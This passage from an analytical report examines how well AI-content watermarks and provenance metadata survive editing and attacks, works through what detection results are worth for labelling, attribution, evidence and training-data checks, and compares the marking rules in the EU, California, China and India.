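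In the reverse case, someone removes the signals from an AI picture, adds a claim that a camera took it, and signs it with a stolen certificate. Young and colleagues acknowledge that showing only high-confidence results doesn't prevent this if the stolen certificate is still on the trusted list. They also say that a conventional offline camera without secure hardware can't support high-confidence results, because an attacker who controls the device may control what it signs.

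In a third scenario, someone changes the date in a photo's ordinary unsigned metadata to present an old disaster as a current one. A tool that shows only signed information avoids this, but would also hide the correct date on most genuine photos.

These scenarios are illustrations, and Young and colleagues didn't test how viewers would respond to them. The Nikon case shows that the second scenario is realistic, although Horshack exploited a flaw in the camera rather than stealing a certificate.

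A signer can also mislead by leaving something out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports a test with 500 AI-generated images that carried Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. The researchers signed the images with manifests that described an ordinary edit and didn't mention AI. The manifests passed the signature check because a signature shows who made a claim, not whether it is true. A separate check still found the AI watermark.

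To fix this, the researchers checked both signals together and flagged contradictions. This method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed and slightly cropped ones. But the researchers knew exactly which watermark to look for, and a contradiction doesn't show which signal is wrong. A real photo with a valid camera manifest and a forged AI watermark would produce the same warning as an AI picture with a false manifest. The check also finds no contradiction if the attacker has removed the watermark.

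### AI marks on a person's own work

People's own work can also end up with an AI mark without any attack. Anthropic warns that if someone asks Claude to proofread, translate, summarise or convert their work, the output can carry a Claude mark. The company says a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and shows only that Claude may have processed the content.

The risk is small for proofreading, which leaves little watermark, but much greater for translation. If a novelist writes a book in Polish and uses Claude to translate it into English, the translation could carry as strong a watermark as a novel Claude had invented, and the detector cannot tell the two apart.

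Images raise the same problem. Young and colleagues note that photo apps may apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. A platform with a single "AI" label could then give a brightened family photo the same label as a picture made entirely from a prompt.

More precise labels would help. A manifest can record that AI changed only part of a picture, and a platform could show that instead of a general warning. Claude's text watermark doesn't record what Claude was asked to do, so a detector should report that Claude may have processed the text, not that Claude wrote it. A reader would need other evidence, such as the novelist's Polish manuscript, to establish who had the ideas.

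## How much survival is enough to hold someone to account?

The survival rate needed depends on the use. A text watermark that survives editing only 17% of the time can be enough to estimate how much AI text is in circulation, or to link a large campaign to one company's model. It isn't enough to accuse a person, and even a watermark that always survived wouldn't be enough, because the text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI identify a company's model, not the person who used it.

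The thresholds in this table are rough estimates based on the calculations below, not official standards.

| Use | Is anyone trying to evade it? | Survival needed | False positive rate needed | What the signal must identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling posts | Sometimes | High, for most AI content | About 1 in a million posts | AI involvement, and how much |
| Estimating how much AI content circulates | Rarely | Can be low, if known | Can be 1%, if known | Involvement of a model that adds marks |
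| Linking a campaign to a model | Yes | Under 20% can be enough for long texts | 1% per text, far lower for the whole campaign | The provider |
| Finding the account | Yes | High if the mark names the user, lower with logs | About 1 in a million across all accounts | The account |
| Evidence against a person | Often | Can be low, because misses are tolerable | 1 in 10,000 or lower, plus other evidence | The person, and what they used AI for |
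| Recognising output in training data | Often | A faint trace | About 1 in a million per model tested | The provider whose output it was |

### What a positive result is worth

How far to trust a positive result depends on the detector's two error rates and on how common marked content is:

odds after a positive result = odds before the check × (survival rate ÷ false positive rate).

Editing makes positive results less reliable as well as rarer. If 100 of 1,000 passages carry a watermark, 80% of the watermarks survive and the detector has a 1% false positive rate, it will flag about 80 marked passages and 9 unmarked ones. A positive result is then right 90% of the time. At 17% survival, the rate OpenAI found after synonyms replaced a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 17 marked passages but still flags 9 unmarked ones, so a positive result is right 65% of the time.

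| Share of passages that are marked | Positive results that are right, 80% survival | Positive results that are right, 17% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% | 65% |
| 1% | 45% | 15% |

A stricter threshold can make positive results much more reliable. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000 and the 30% detection rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's 200-token passages, 99.7% of positive results would be correct if 10% of passages were marked. But the detector would miss 70% of the marked passages.

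### Labelling posts for viewers

Much of the demand for visible labels comes from governments. European Commission guidance on the AI Act says organisations using AI must clearly label deepfakes and unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest. NIST, the US standards agency, covered both labelling and provenance tracking in its 2024 report on synthetic content.

Most people who post AI content aren't trying to hide it, so a signal used for labelling needs to survive uploads more than it needs to resist attacks. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 49 US and EU policy documents, distinguishes these properties as "honest" and "adversarial" robustness.

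False positives are a harder problem because platforms are so large. At 100 million uploads a day, a 1% false positive rate would produce about a million false flags. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. A rate of 0.1%, as in DeepMind's image tests, would produce 100,000 false flags a day. A rate of one in a million would produce 100, which a small appeals team could handle.

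A label can also mislead when the detector is right. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* recounts how Meta changed its first labelling policy after users complained that it treated retouched photos as if AI had made them from scratch. Labels on text seem to cause a similar misunderstanding. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, partly because they assumed AI had written them entirely.

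Even accurate labels have modest effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested them on a representative sample of UK adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Research reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* suggests that "AI-generated" labels reduce belief in misleading posts but barely change people's intention to engage with them. Labels warning that a post may mislead were better at discouraging sharing. A watermark detector can't provide that warning because it doesn't check whether a post is true.

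### Do partial labels make unmarked fakes more convincing?

Supporters of imperfect marks point out that many people will never try to remove one. Edwards, a legal scholar, doubts the value of labelling rules but still expects ordinary users to go along with automatic marks, while "the unscrupulous will evade them" (*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, 2026). *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that an imperfect mark can still be useful, because the effort of avoiding it may deter some misuse and slow the spread of the rest.

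The main objection is that viewers may trust an unlabelled fake more once they are used to seeing labels. Research on misinformation warnings has found such an "implied truth effect". According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. They may assume the others have passed a fact-check. An "AI-generated" label doesn't imply fact-checking, so its effect could be weaker.

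Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested AI labels by asking 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts illustrated with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images, but also less likely to believe true ones. They also made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a guide to whether the claim was true. Viewers can't tell an AI picture that has lost its mark from an ordinary unlabelled photo, so the picture would presumably gain credibility in the same way.

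Whether the benefit outweighs this harm depends on how many fakes get a label. For example, a feed might contain 100 fake AI pictures and 100 false posts that use real photos. If a label lowers belief in a fake by 20 percentage points, and seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in every unlabelled fake and false post by 3 points, labelling reduces overall belief in falsehoods only if it covers at least 27 of the 100 fakes. These effect sizes are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out the harm to true posts. Indicator's first audit found correct labels on about a third of AI posts, which would be barely enough. The share is probably lower for deceptive posts, because Indicator did not try to evade the labels.

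Labelling careless users' posts still seems worthwhile, particularly as coverage improves, but platforms should avoid implying that they have checked every unlabelled post. This objection applies only to labels that viewers can see, because a hidden watermark that only investigators check can't make an unmarked fake more believable to the public.

Universities and workplaces that rely on detectors could face a similar problem. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that if watermark detection becomes the authoritative test for AI use, technically skilled users will escape suspicion even more easily than they do now.

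### Estimating how much AI content circulates

Universities, publishers and streaming services may want to know how much AI content they receive without judging any one item. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* compares this to testing wastewater, which shows how far an infection has spread without diagnosing anyone. A university could use that overall figure to redesign its assessments instead of charging individual students with misconduct. People also have less reason to remove a mark when it won't be used to punish them.

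This use can tolerate poor survival because the analyst can correct for known error rates:

share marked = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (survival rate − false positive rate).

If 10% of passages are marked, survival is 17% and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector flags 2.6% of all passages. The formula gives (2.6% − 1%) ÷ (17% − 1%) = 10%. With a random sample of 10,000 passages, the estimate would be within about two percentage points of the true share 95% of the time.

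However, the analyst has to know both the survival rate and the false positive rate. Someone who assumed a survival rate of 80% when it was really 17% would conclude that only 2% of the passages were marked. If the false positive rate were really 2%, the same calculation would give about 16%.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* says that watermark detection is "largely calibrated by construction", unlike wastewater testing, because the provider controls how the mark is added and detected. That is reasonable for false positives, but the provider doesn't control how people edit the text afterwards. A university could ask volunteers to edit marked essays as they normally would and measure how many marks survive. If it can't, it can still calculate a minimum by assuming that every mark survives, which gives 1.6% in this example.

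The estimate covers only models whose marks the detector recognises, so it would miss students who switched to an unmarked model. It also needs a representative sample of the content, which is easy to get for a university checking its own submissions but difficult for outsiders studying a social platform.

### Linking a misuse campaign to a provider's model

Investigators of fraud or propaganda campaigns may want to know which company's model wrote the material. The company could then look for the accounts responsible and fix whatever safeguard failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on using watermarks to attribute content in this way. The people running these campaigns have a motive to remove the watermark, but investigators can combine evidence from many texts.

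Suppose investigators have 50 edited passages from one campaign, each with a 17% chance of a detectable watermark. If the results are independent, the chance of at least four detections is 98%. With a 1% false positive rate, 50 unmarked passages would produce four or more detections 0.2% of the time. Investigators can therefore identify the source of the campaign even when the signal is too weak to judge a single passage.

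An investigator who screens many suspected campaigns needs a stricter rule. Requiring four detections would produce about 16 false alarms across 10,000 sets of 50 unmarked passages. Requiring six would reduce the expected number to about 0.1 and still find 87% of the marked campaigns.

The independence assumption may well be wrong. Campaigns often reuse text, and copies of one passage are likely to get the same detection result. If the 50 passages were ten texts with five near-identical copies each, a single detected text would produce five detections. The rule would then find 84% of marked campaigns, but its false alarm rate would rise from 0.2% to nearly 10%. Investigators should merge near-duplicates before counting. The results also depend on one another if the same person or tool edited every passage, because heavy editing could then erase the watermark from the whole campaign.

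Campaigns of short posts are harder to detect. OpenAI's 17% figure is for 400-token texts. If scores follow a bell curve, 40-token posts with the same amount of editing would have a survival rate of about 3%, and the four-detection rule would find only 6% of campaigns with 50 such posts. Adding up the underlying scores, instead of counting yes-or-no results, would find about 55% of them at the same false alarm rate. But according to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark. Giving approved investigators the scores would make them much better at identifying campaigns, but if that access leaked, it would help attackers test their edits.

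Finding a company's watermark doesn't show that its model planned the campaign, because the operators may have written the posts themselves and used the model to translate them.

### Finding the account behind it

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that when an AI agent causes harm, investigators need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. A text watermark like Claude's helps only to identify the system. A match with Anthropic's key points to Claude, which a great many people use, but Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key can reveal the user, their organisation or the chat.

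A provider could instead give each user a separate key. The detector would have to try every key, and each attempt would be another chance to name the wrong person. With a billion users, keeping the overall risk to one in a million would require a false positive rate of about one in 10^15 for each key. In the earlier green-list example, a 200-token passage would need 103 green tokens to meet that rate, but an unedited marked passage has only 100 on average. About 36% of unedited marked passages would reach 103, and almost none would after someone replaced a quarter of the words.

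Images have more room than text for marks that identify a user. About 50 bits would be enough to identify one of a billion users at the same level of risk, and SynthID-O holds 136 bits. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* also concludes that personalised marks are much less realistic for text than for images or video.

For text, using the provider's logs is more practical. Investigators identify the company from the watermark, and the company searches its records for similar output. A log entry can include the account, the time and the prompt, which may show what the user was trying to do. The provider can also combine weak matches. Suppose the search finds the right entry for only ten of the campaign's 50 passages, and all ten lead to one account. The 40 wrong matches would mostly lead to different accounts. If they fell at random among a million equally active accounts, the chance that any two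 shared an account would be under 0.1%. In reality, heavy users would attract more wrong matches, and a campaign can spread its requests across many accounts.

Governance researchers have proposed identifiers that would make AI agents, which act as well as write, easier to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking an agent's actions to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. These identifiers would cover actions such as payments, which may leave no text to watermark. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update says it is too early to know whether such identifiers will work at scale.

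Existing records can partly fill this gap. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself to a service, could help investigators trace an incident. IP addresses may also help, though they don't reliably identify a particular agent. These records lead at most to an account or a device, which may have been shared or stolen.

The privacy objection to marks that identify users is strong. Such a mark could expose a whistleblower or dissident as easily as a fraudster, and it would be attached to everyone's output, not just criminals'. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* warns that the marks' value for surveillance could become the commercial reason for adopting them. Agent identifiers could similarly help attackers target particular agents and their users, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

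Even an anonymous mark can reveal something when the text appears under its author's name. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that someone could scan a person's public posts to learn which topics they need AI help with, then use this information for phishing or to damage their reputation. This is a good reason to restrict access to text detectors. Anthropic's private preview does so, though law enforcement is among the eligible organisations.

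Keeping identity in the provider's logs rather than in the mark seems the better compromise. The provider can then require a legal request or evidence of serious abuse before it looks anyone up. The main drawbacks are that the provider must store people's conversations and that outsiders depend on its cooperation.

### Evidence against a named person

Teachers, employers and courts may want to know whether a particular person used AI. The person may have paraphrased the text to hide this, or may have done nothing wrong. Because a false accusation can do serious harm, it is better for a detector to miss many real cases than to flag an innocent person.

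A 1% false positive rate is too high for routine checks. A student who never uses AI but submits 20 essays a year would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, that chance would be 0.2%.

But such a strict detector would catch little edited text. If scores follow a bell curve, OpenAI's 17% survival rate would drop to about 1% at a false positive rate of one in 10,000. If 10% of essays carried the mark, only about 91% of the few positive results would be correct. For moderately edited text of this length, no threshold would both catch many users and be reliable enough to support an accusation.

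Some evidence suggests that text detectors can meet the stricter limit on false positives. Sander and colleagues ran TextSeal's detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and its false positive rate stayed at or below the intended level, down to about one in 10,000. Student essays could give different results. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* recommends checking whether false positives are more common for particular groups, such as people learning English. A keyed watermark is probably less prone to this bias than a classifier that looks for AI-sounding style, but a university should test for it before relying on the results.

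People also tend to misread these numbers. A 1% false positive rate does not mean a flagged student is 99% likely to have used AI, as the 65% in the earlier example shows. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that courts are better placed than plagiarism panels to handle this, because lawyers can call experts to challenge statistical evidence. Edwards is less confident and expects confusion among lower-court judges who lack the training and budget for forensics.

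Even a correct detection can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. Edwards points out that it also doesn't prove who gave the instructions or what they intended, and compares it to a car's registration, which identifies the keeper but not who was driving during an accident.

A watermark may matter most in court when someone has tried to remove it. Edwards expects lawyers to treat the use of a removal tool as strong evidence in copyright or consumer protection cases. But lawyers could also point to such tools to argue that watermarks prove nothing. Developer Guillaume Meyer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

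A teacher who detects a watermark can reasonably ask the student about drafts or how they developed the argument. A finding of misconduct should depend on the student's answers and the course rules. In a criminal or civil case, account records and the suspect's devices would usually be much stronger evidence than the watermark.

### Recognising model output in training data

A text watermark can pass to a model trained on watermarked text, as TextSeal's did, because the model learns to favour some of the same word choices. AI companies could use this to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their output.

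Sander and colleagues had a "teacher" model solve up to 5,000 maths problems while adding one of three watermarks. They kept about 2,000 to 2,400 good solutions for each watermark and used them to train a smaller "student" model. They showed the student the same solutions, recorded the token it rated most likely at each point, and scored those predictions with the teacher's secret key. They counted each repeated run of words only once per solution, because the student might otherwise have copied a marked word from earlier in the text.

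All three watermarks, TextSeal, SynthID-Text and Aaronson's method, left a clear trace in the student models. In the strongest TextSeal result, the chance of a score that high without a watermark was about 4 in 10^110. The copied solutions were still useful with the watermark, raising the students' scores on a standard maths test from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%.

The test can detect a very faint trace because it combines well over a million predictions. In the green-list example, where a quarter of tokens are green by chance, a rise from 25% to about 25.18% across 1.5 million independent predictions would give a z-score of 5. Chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in three million tests.

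A real competitor would be harder to catch than the students in the experiment. The test requires the student's prediction at every position, which is easy to get from an open-weight model but not from a company that shares only finished answers. It also requires the text used in training, or a good guess at it, which the teacher's owner might find in its own logs. The students in the experiment learned only from marked solutions, but a competitor could mix in other data or paraphrase the text first, and both would weaken the trace.

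Even a very clear trace doesn't prove unauthorised copying, because as marked text spreads online, models trained on ordinary web pages will learn from some of it. To show that a competitor took the output directly, the provider could test whether the trace is stronger for answers it sent to the competitor's accounts than for similar answers it sent to other customers.

Companies can also use watermarks to keep AI text out of their own training data. Usually nobody is trying to defeat this check, and a 1% false positive rate would discard only 1% of human writing. But at a 17% survival rate, the filter would let through 83% of the edited AI text.

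## Do laws and company promises match the evidence?

Rules in the EU, California and India require durable marks only as far as technically feasible. Those rules and China's set no minimum survival rate. Some companies have gone further and promised more than their marks achieve. In August 2026, more than half of the AI providers in one survey had no public detector of their own.

### What Article 50(2) requires

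Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce in a form that machines can detect. The marks and detectors must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies can also take account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

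The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a robust solution as one that can still tell the provider's content from other content after "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". The guidelines don't specify how much marked content must remain detectable, after how strong an edit, or at what false positive rate.

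"Technically feasible" covers anything a company could implement with currently available technology. The test is the same for every company, so a start-up can't argue that a standard watermark is too difficult for its own engineers, although it can point to the cost. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which excludes experimental research. The newest watermarks that are proven to resist some removal attacks are therefore probably not compulsory yet, but they could become so because providers must update their methods as good practice improves.

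The rule does not cover some of the content that is hardest to watermark. The guidelines exclude source code, including comments that form an integral part of it, and very short outputs such as single words and image captions. The Commission reasons that the law aims to help people recognise AI content, and code is mainly for computers. But the exclusion also means companies don't have to watermark text in which the model often has little choice of words.

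These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave companies until December 2 to add marks to the output of systems already on the market (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Companies don't have to mark anything their systems generated before August 2. A lot of lawfully unmarked AI content will therefore stay online, which is another reason not to treat a missing mark as evidence that a person made something.

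### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have followed it. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

Signatories must mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry ordinary metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Fingerprints and provider logs are optional. A company may use a single technique if it can prove it works at least as well as the two combined.

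The two-layer rule follows from the Code's premise that in most cases "no single marking technique suffices". The Microsoft researchers agree, although *The Decoder*'s article *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* contrasted their findings with the new laws. The second layer adds less robustness than one might expect, however. Signatories have to meet the standard with all their marks together, and uploads usually remove the metadata, so for most shared copies the result depends on the watermark.

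The Code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and accepts that they may be less reliable in shorter passages than in very long ones. This is reasonable, since OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of unedited 200-token passages on psychology. But most social media posts are under 200 tokens, so a propaganda campaign could post thousands of AI-written comments that the Code doesn't require anyone to watermark.

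Signatories must also provide free detection. A company with fewer than 1 million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and regulators always get free, unlimited access. This could make it much easier for outsiders to measure survival rates, because daily limits are one of the main obstacles they face. Signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

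The Code also requires any replacement for a retired detector to recognise older marks. A company that closes without providing a replacement must give its detector to the authorities. This would keep old watermarks readable by regulators, though not necessarily by the public.

### A long list of tests and no pass mark

The Code is unusually specific about the changes that marks should survive, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, changes in playback speed, and recording a screen or loudspeaker. For text, the list includes synonyms, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also assess deliberate removal, regeneration and copying of marks.

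Read literally, the list would rule out the text watermarks companies now use, because paraphrasing usually removes them. They remain legal because robustness is required only "to the extent technically feasible". IPTC says that no technical solution currently meets all four of the Act's criteria, and describes the Code as a way for signatories to work towards them.

The Code requires signatories to show "low error rates" but gives no figure, and it doesn't specify how tightly to crop a picture or how many words to replace in tests. Companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They can choose whether to bring in independent experts, but they must give their compliance documents to authorities on request.

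This leaves companies a lot of room to choose a flattering test. In the earlier 48-bit example, the same damaged watermark had a survival rate of 23% or 98%, depending on the threshold. A company could truthfully report either number, and readers could tell the difference only if they knew the false positive rate. A useful legal standard would need to set the survival rate, the strength of the edit and the highest acceptable false positive rate.

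The drafts of the Code were stricter in places. According to the law firm Freshfields, the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video. Under the final Code, signatories must make different companies' detectors work together by February 2, 2027, and such a watermark is one of several ways to help do this. The first draft also required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary". The final Code makes logging optional, which is better for privacy but weakens the best available method for tracing paraphrased text.

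### The gap at the platforms

Most signed metadata disappears when someone uploads a file, but Article 50(2) of the AI Act puts its duties on AI providers. The European Commission says platforms that only distribute other people's AI content are not responsible under the Act, though it "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. The Code also encourages signatories that run platforms to keep metadata, but defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

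An AI company can therefore comply fully and still have its metadata removed minutes later. The watermark requirement only partly makes up for this. The AI Act does not require platforms, which cause most of the loss, to prevent it, though other EU laws may apply to them, especially the largest ones.

### California's duties for platforms

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50(2). It covers providers with more than 1 million monthly users and applies to images, video and audio, but not text. Each provider must offer a free detection tool and add a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

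That wording is stronger than the EU's "robust" but no more measurable. It doesn't define how much skill or time removing the disclosure must take to count as extraordinarily difficult.

Starting on January 1, 2027, a 2025 amendment will require platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and to let users inspect it. It will also bar them from knowingly stripping such data where keeping it is technically feasible. New cameras and recorders will have to support provenance disclosures from 2028.

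The duty not to strip provenance data addresses the largest loss found in platform audits and tests. Its effect will depend on the word "knowingly", since many systems drop metadata as a side effect of resizing. A platform will struggle to claim ignorance after journalists have published tests of its uploads. It could argue that it can't feasibly keep a manifest valid through compression, although it could sign a new one.

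### China and India

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on certain AI content and hidden labels in file metadata that identify the provider and the content. They encourage watermarks, but the only hidden label they require is metadata, which is the kind most easily lost.

China relies more on platforms and legal prohibitions than on durable marks. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If it is missing, they can still mark a post as possibly AI-generated if the user declared it, or as suspected AI-generated if the platform found traces of AI. The measures also ban people from maliciously deleting or forging labels, or providing tools to do so. An accompanying national standard sets numerical requirements for visible labels, such as a minimum text height of 5% of an image's shortest side, but none for how many hidden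 labels should survive an edit.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed "permanent metadata" or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. They must not let users remove the label or the embedded data. The largest social platforms must also ask users whether uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers. An earlier draft required visible labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the final rules dropped that figure.

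The term "permanent metadata" doesn't fit the evidence well. Even if a service stops its users from deleting the metadata in its app, a screenshot won't include it.

| Rule | Required durability of hidden marks | Examples of numbers it sets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Robust, where technically feasible | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Robust to a list of edits and assessed against attacks, where feasible | Two layers for most media; watermarks for text over 200 tokens |
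| California | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible | 1 million users for AI providers; 2 million for platforms |
| China | Metadata that people may not maliciously delete | Minimum size of visible labels |
| India | Permanent metadata or a similar mechanism, where feasible | None for hidden marks |

### The August 2026 census of detectors

After the EU and California rules took effect, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, looked for the detectors that AI companies were supposed to offer. They examined 13 providers that passed California's traffic threshold: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

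Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Indicator describes this as an apparent breach of current law. That conclusion is better supported for California, whose rules already applied, than for the EU, which had given existing systems until December. The EU Code also lets a company rely on a shared detector or publish a specification that others can use to build one, so a company without its own tool might still comply there.

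In 243 tests by Indicator and WITNESS, only one company's dedicated detector identified all the images made by that company's own AI. This is a poor result, because these detectors are mainly meant to recognise their own company's output.

The other tools may still have been useful. If the tests had been spread evenly over six detectors, each would have faced about 40 images. A detector that catches 98% of its company's images would still have a more than 50% chance of missing at least one of those 40. A perfect score on 40 images is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 93%. The census most strongly supports the finding that many people had no official tool to try.

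Only the 82 signatories of the Code's section on marking had agreed to build a detector, according to Indicator. All providers that offer generative systems in the EU must still make their content detectable in some way.

### From the White House commitments to legal duties

Companies made similar promises well before these laws applied. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily committed to the White House to develop robust provenance or watermarking systems for AI-generated audio and visual content, and tools to identify content from their own systems. The commitments didn't cover text, define "robust" or set a deadline for marking content.

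The companies made slow progress. In May 2024, OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee and, in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, announced tools to help researchers identify its content. It now has a public verification tool. But in Indicator's first platform audit, more than two years after the White House announcement, Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

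### Checking the main claims

The verdicts below apply to the broad form of each claim.

| Claim | Where it appears | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marks survive cropping and screenshots | Company announcements | Partly supported |
| Marks are very hard to remove | California's legal standard | Contradicted |
| Content Credentials let viewers check origin | C2PA and government guidance | Partly supported |
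| Marking curbs deception | European Commission | Partly supported |
| Legal mandates spread marking | Defenders of the new laws | Supported |

**Cropping and screenshots.** Good image watermarks can survive many crops, and Google's partner version of SynthID did so in its developers' tests. Meta promised this without limits, but its detector missed 55% of the heavily cropped images in the Reuters test. The claim that signals survive screenshots is plausible for watermarks and false for metadata, but companies have published few survival rates. Signatories of the EU Code must now test both cropping and screenshots, and publishing the results would show whether the claim deserves a better verdict.

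**Difficulty of removal.** Metadata is trivial to remove, and paraphrasing with another model removes most of a text watermark. Removing image watermarks takes more skill, but eight attacks erased SynthID from all 20 pictures in a 2026 test. Watermarks can fairly be called harder to remove than metadata, since some casual users of AI apps would still struggle to remove one. But no widely used mark with published attack results can fairly be called "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. A company might still comply with California's law, which requires that level of difficulty only as far as is feasible.

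A viewer who has the original file can use Content Credentials to check who signed it. C2PA now runs an official list of trusted certificate authorities as part of a conformance programme, replacing an unofficial list it maintained internally. This makes it clearer which signers to trust.

US and allied security agencies promoted the standard in January 2025. Their guidance, the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, describes it as a way to record, verify and manage provenance, and says it was on a fast track to become an international standard.

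Most viewers never receive the original file. *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026), from the photography site Fstoppers, reports that as of April 2026, pictures on Instagram and X reached viewers with no provenance they could verify. So although the claim is true of the technology, it is mostly false in everyday use.

The European Commission says in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that transparency helps people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". The labelling experiments support part of this claim, but they also showed harmful side effects.

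*What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photo from July 2026 that showed US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. Detection tools found an invisible watermark that had survived long enough to expose the fake, but the photo had already gone viral. If 80% of a picture's views come before anyone checks it, a warning can appear on only the remaining 20%, even with a perfect detector. To do much better, platforms would have to check for watermarks at upload.

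The timing strongly supports the claim that the laws are spreading marking. KO Insights' *Watermarking comes to AI content, but what does it mean?* notes that Anthropic explained its marks on August 11, nine days after the EU rules took effect, and applies them at the model level. OpenAI presented its text watermark as a response to the EU rules. Indicator found providers that publicly committed to watermarking only after the two laws had taken effect. Some companies were already marking images voluntarily, so the laws probably made the most difference for text and for smaller providers.

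### What critics and defenders say

*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the US research institute RAND, warns against overstating what provenance systems can deliver for security, according to *Digital Provenance*, a technology assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. Rubinlake also notes that a record of where content came from doesn't establish that the content is accurate. It recommends testing provenance tools in high-risk work, such as news and public communications, and documenting what a result does and doesn't prove.

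The Nikon case and the security analysis of C2PA support RAND's warning, and anyone who sells a valid manifest as proof that content is true is overpromising. Rubinlake also cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically.

In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) raises the related worry that people will place too much trust in content marked as genuine. The worry applies more to badges on camera photos than to watermarks on AI pictures, because people may stop checking a picture when a badge appears to certify it as real.

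Mike Masnick argues in an August 2026 post on Techdirt's *Watermarks* page that the EU law targets a threat that "never really materialized" and that the burden will fall on people who use AI properly. The McConnell photo shows that the threat is real in at least some cases, though one viral fake doesn't show how common it is. Masnick's argument about the burden is stronger, since people's own translated work can end up with an AI mark while determined deceivers avoid one.

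Masnick also thinks Anthropic's marking looks broader than the law requires. The EU exempts tools that only assist with standard editing and those that don't substantially change what the user supplied. A provider that marks everything at the model level doesn't have to decide which requests qualify for an exemption, but it also marks work that might be exempt.

Provenance rules can also put privacy at risk. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker who records corporate wrongdoing and wants to send the footage to reporters anonymously. Provenance data could help reveal her identity, even though she hasn't used AI. Rules that stop platforms from stripping metadata could increase this risk if they also preserve identifying details. The EU Code asks companies to keep sensitive information out of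 AI marks, and California's law distinguishes data about a system from data about a person. Both approaches depend on software correctly separating sensitive or personal data from other provenance data.

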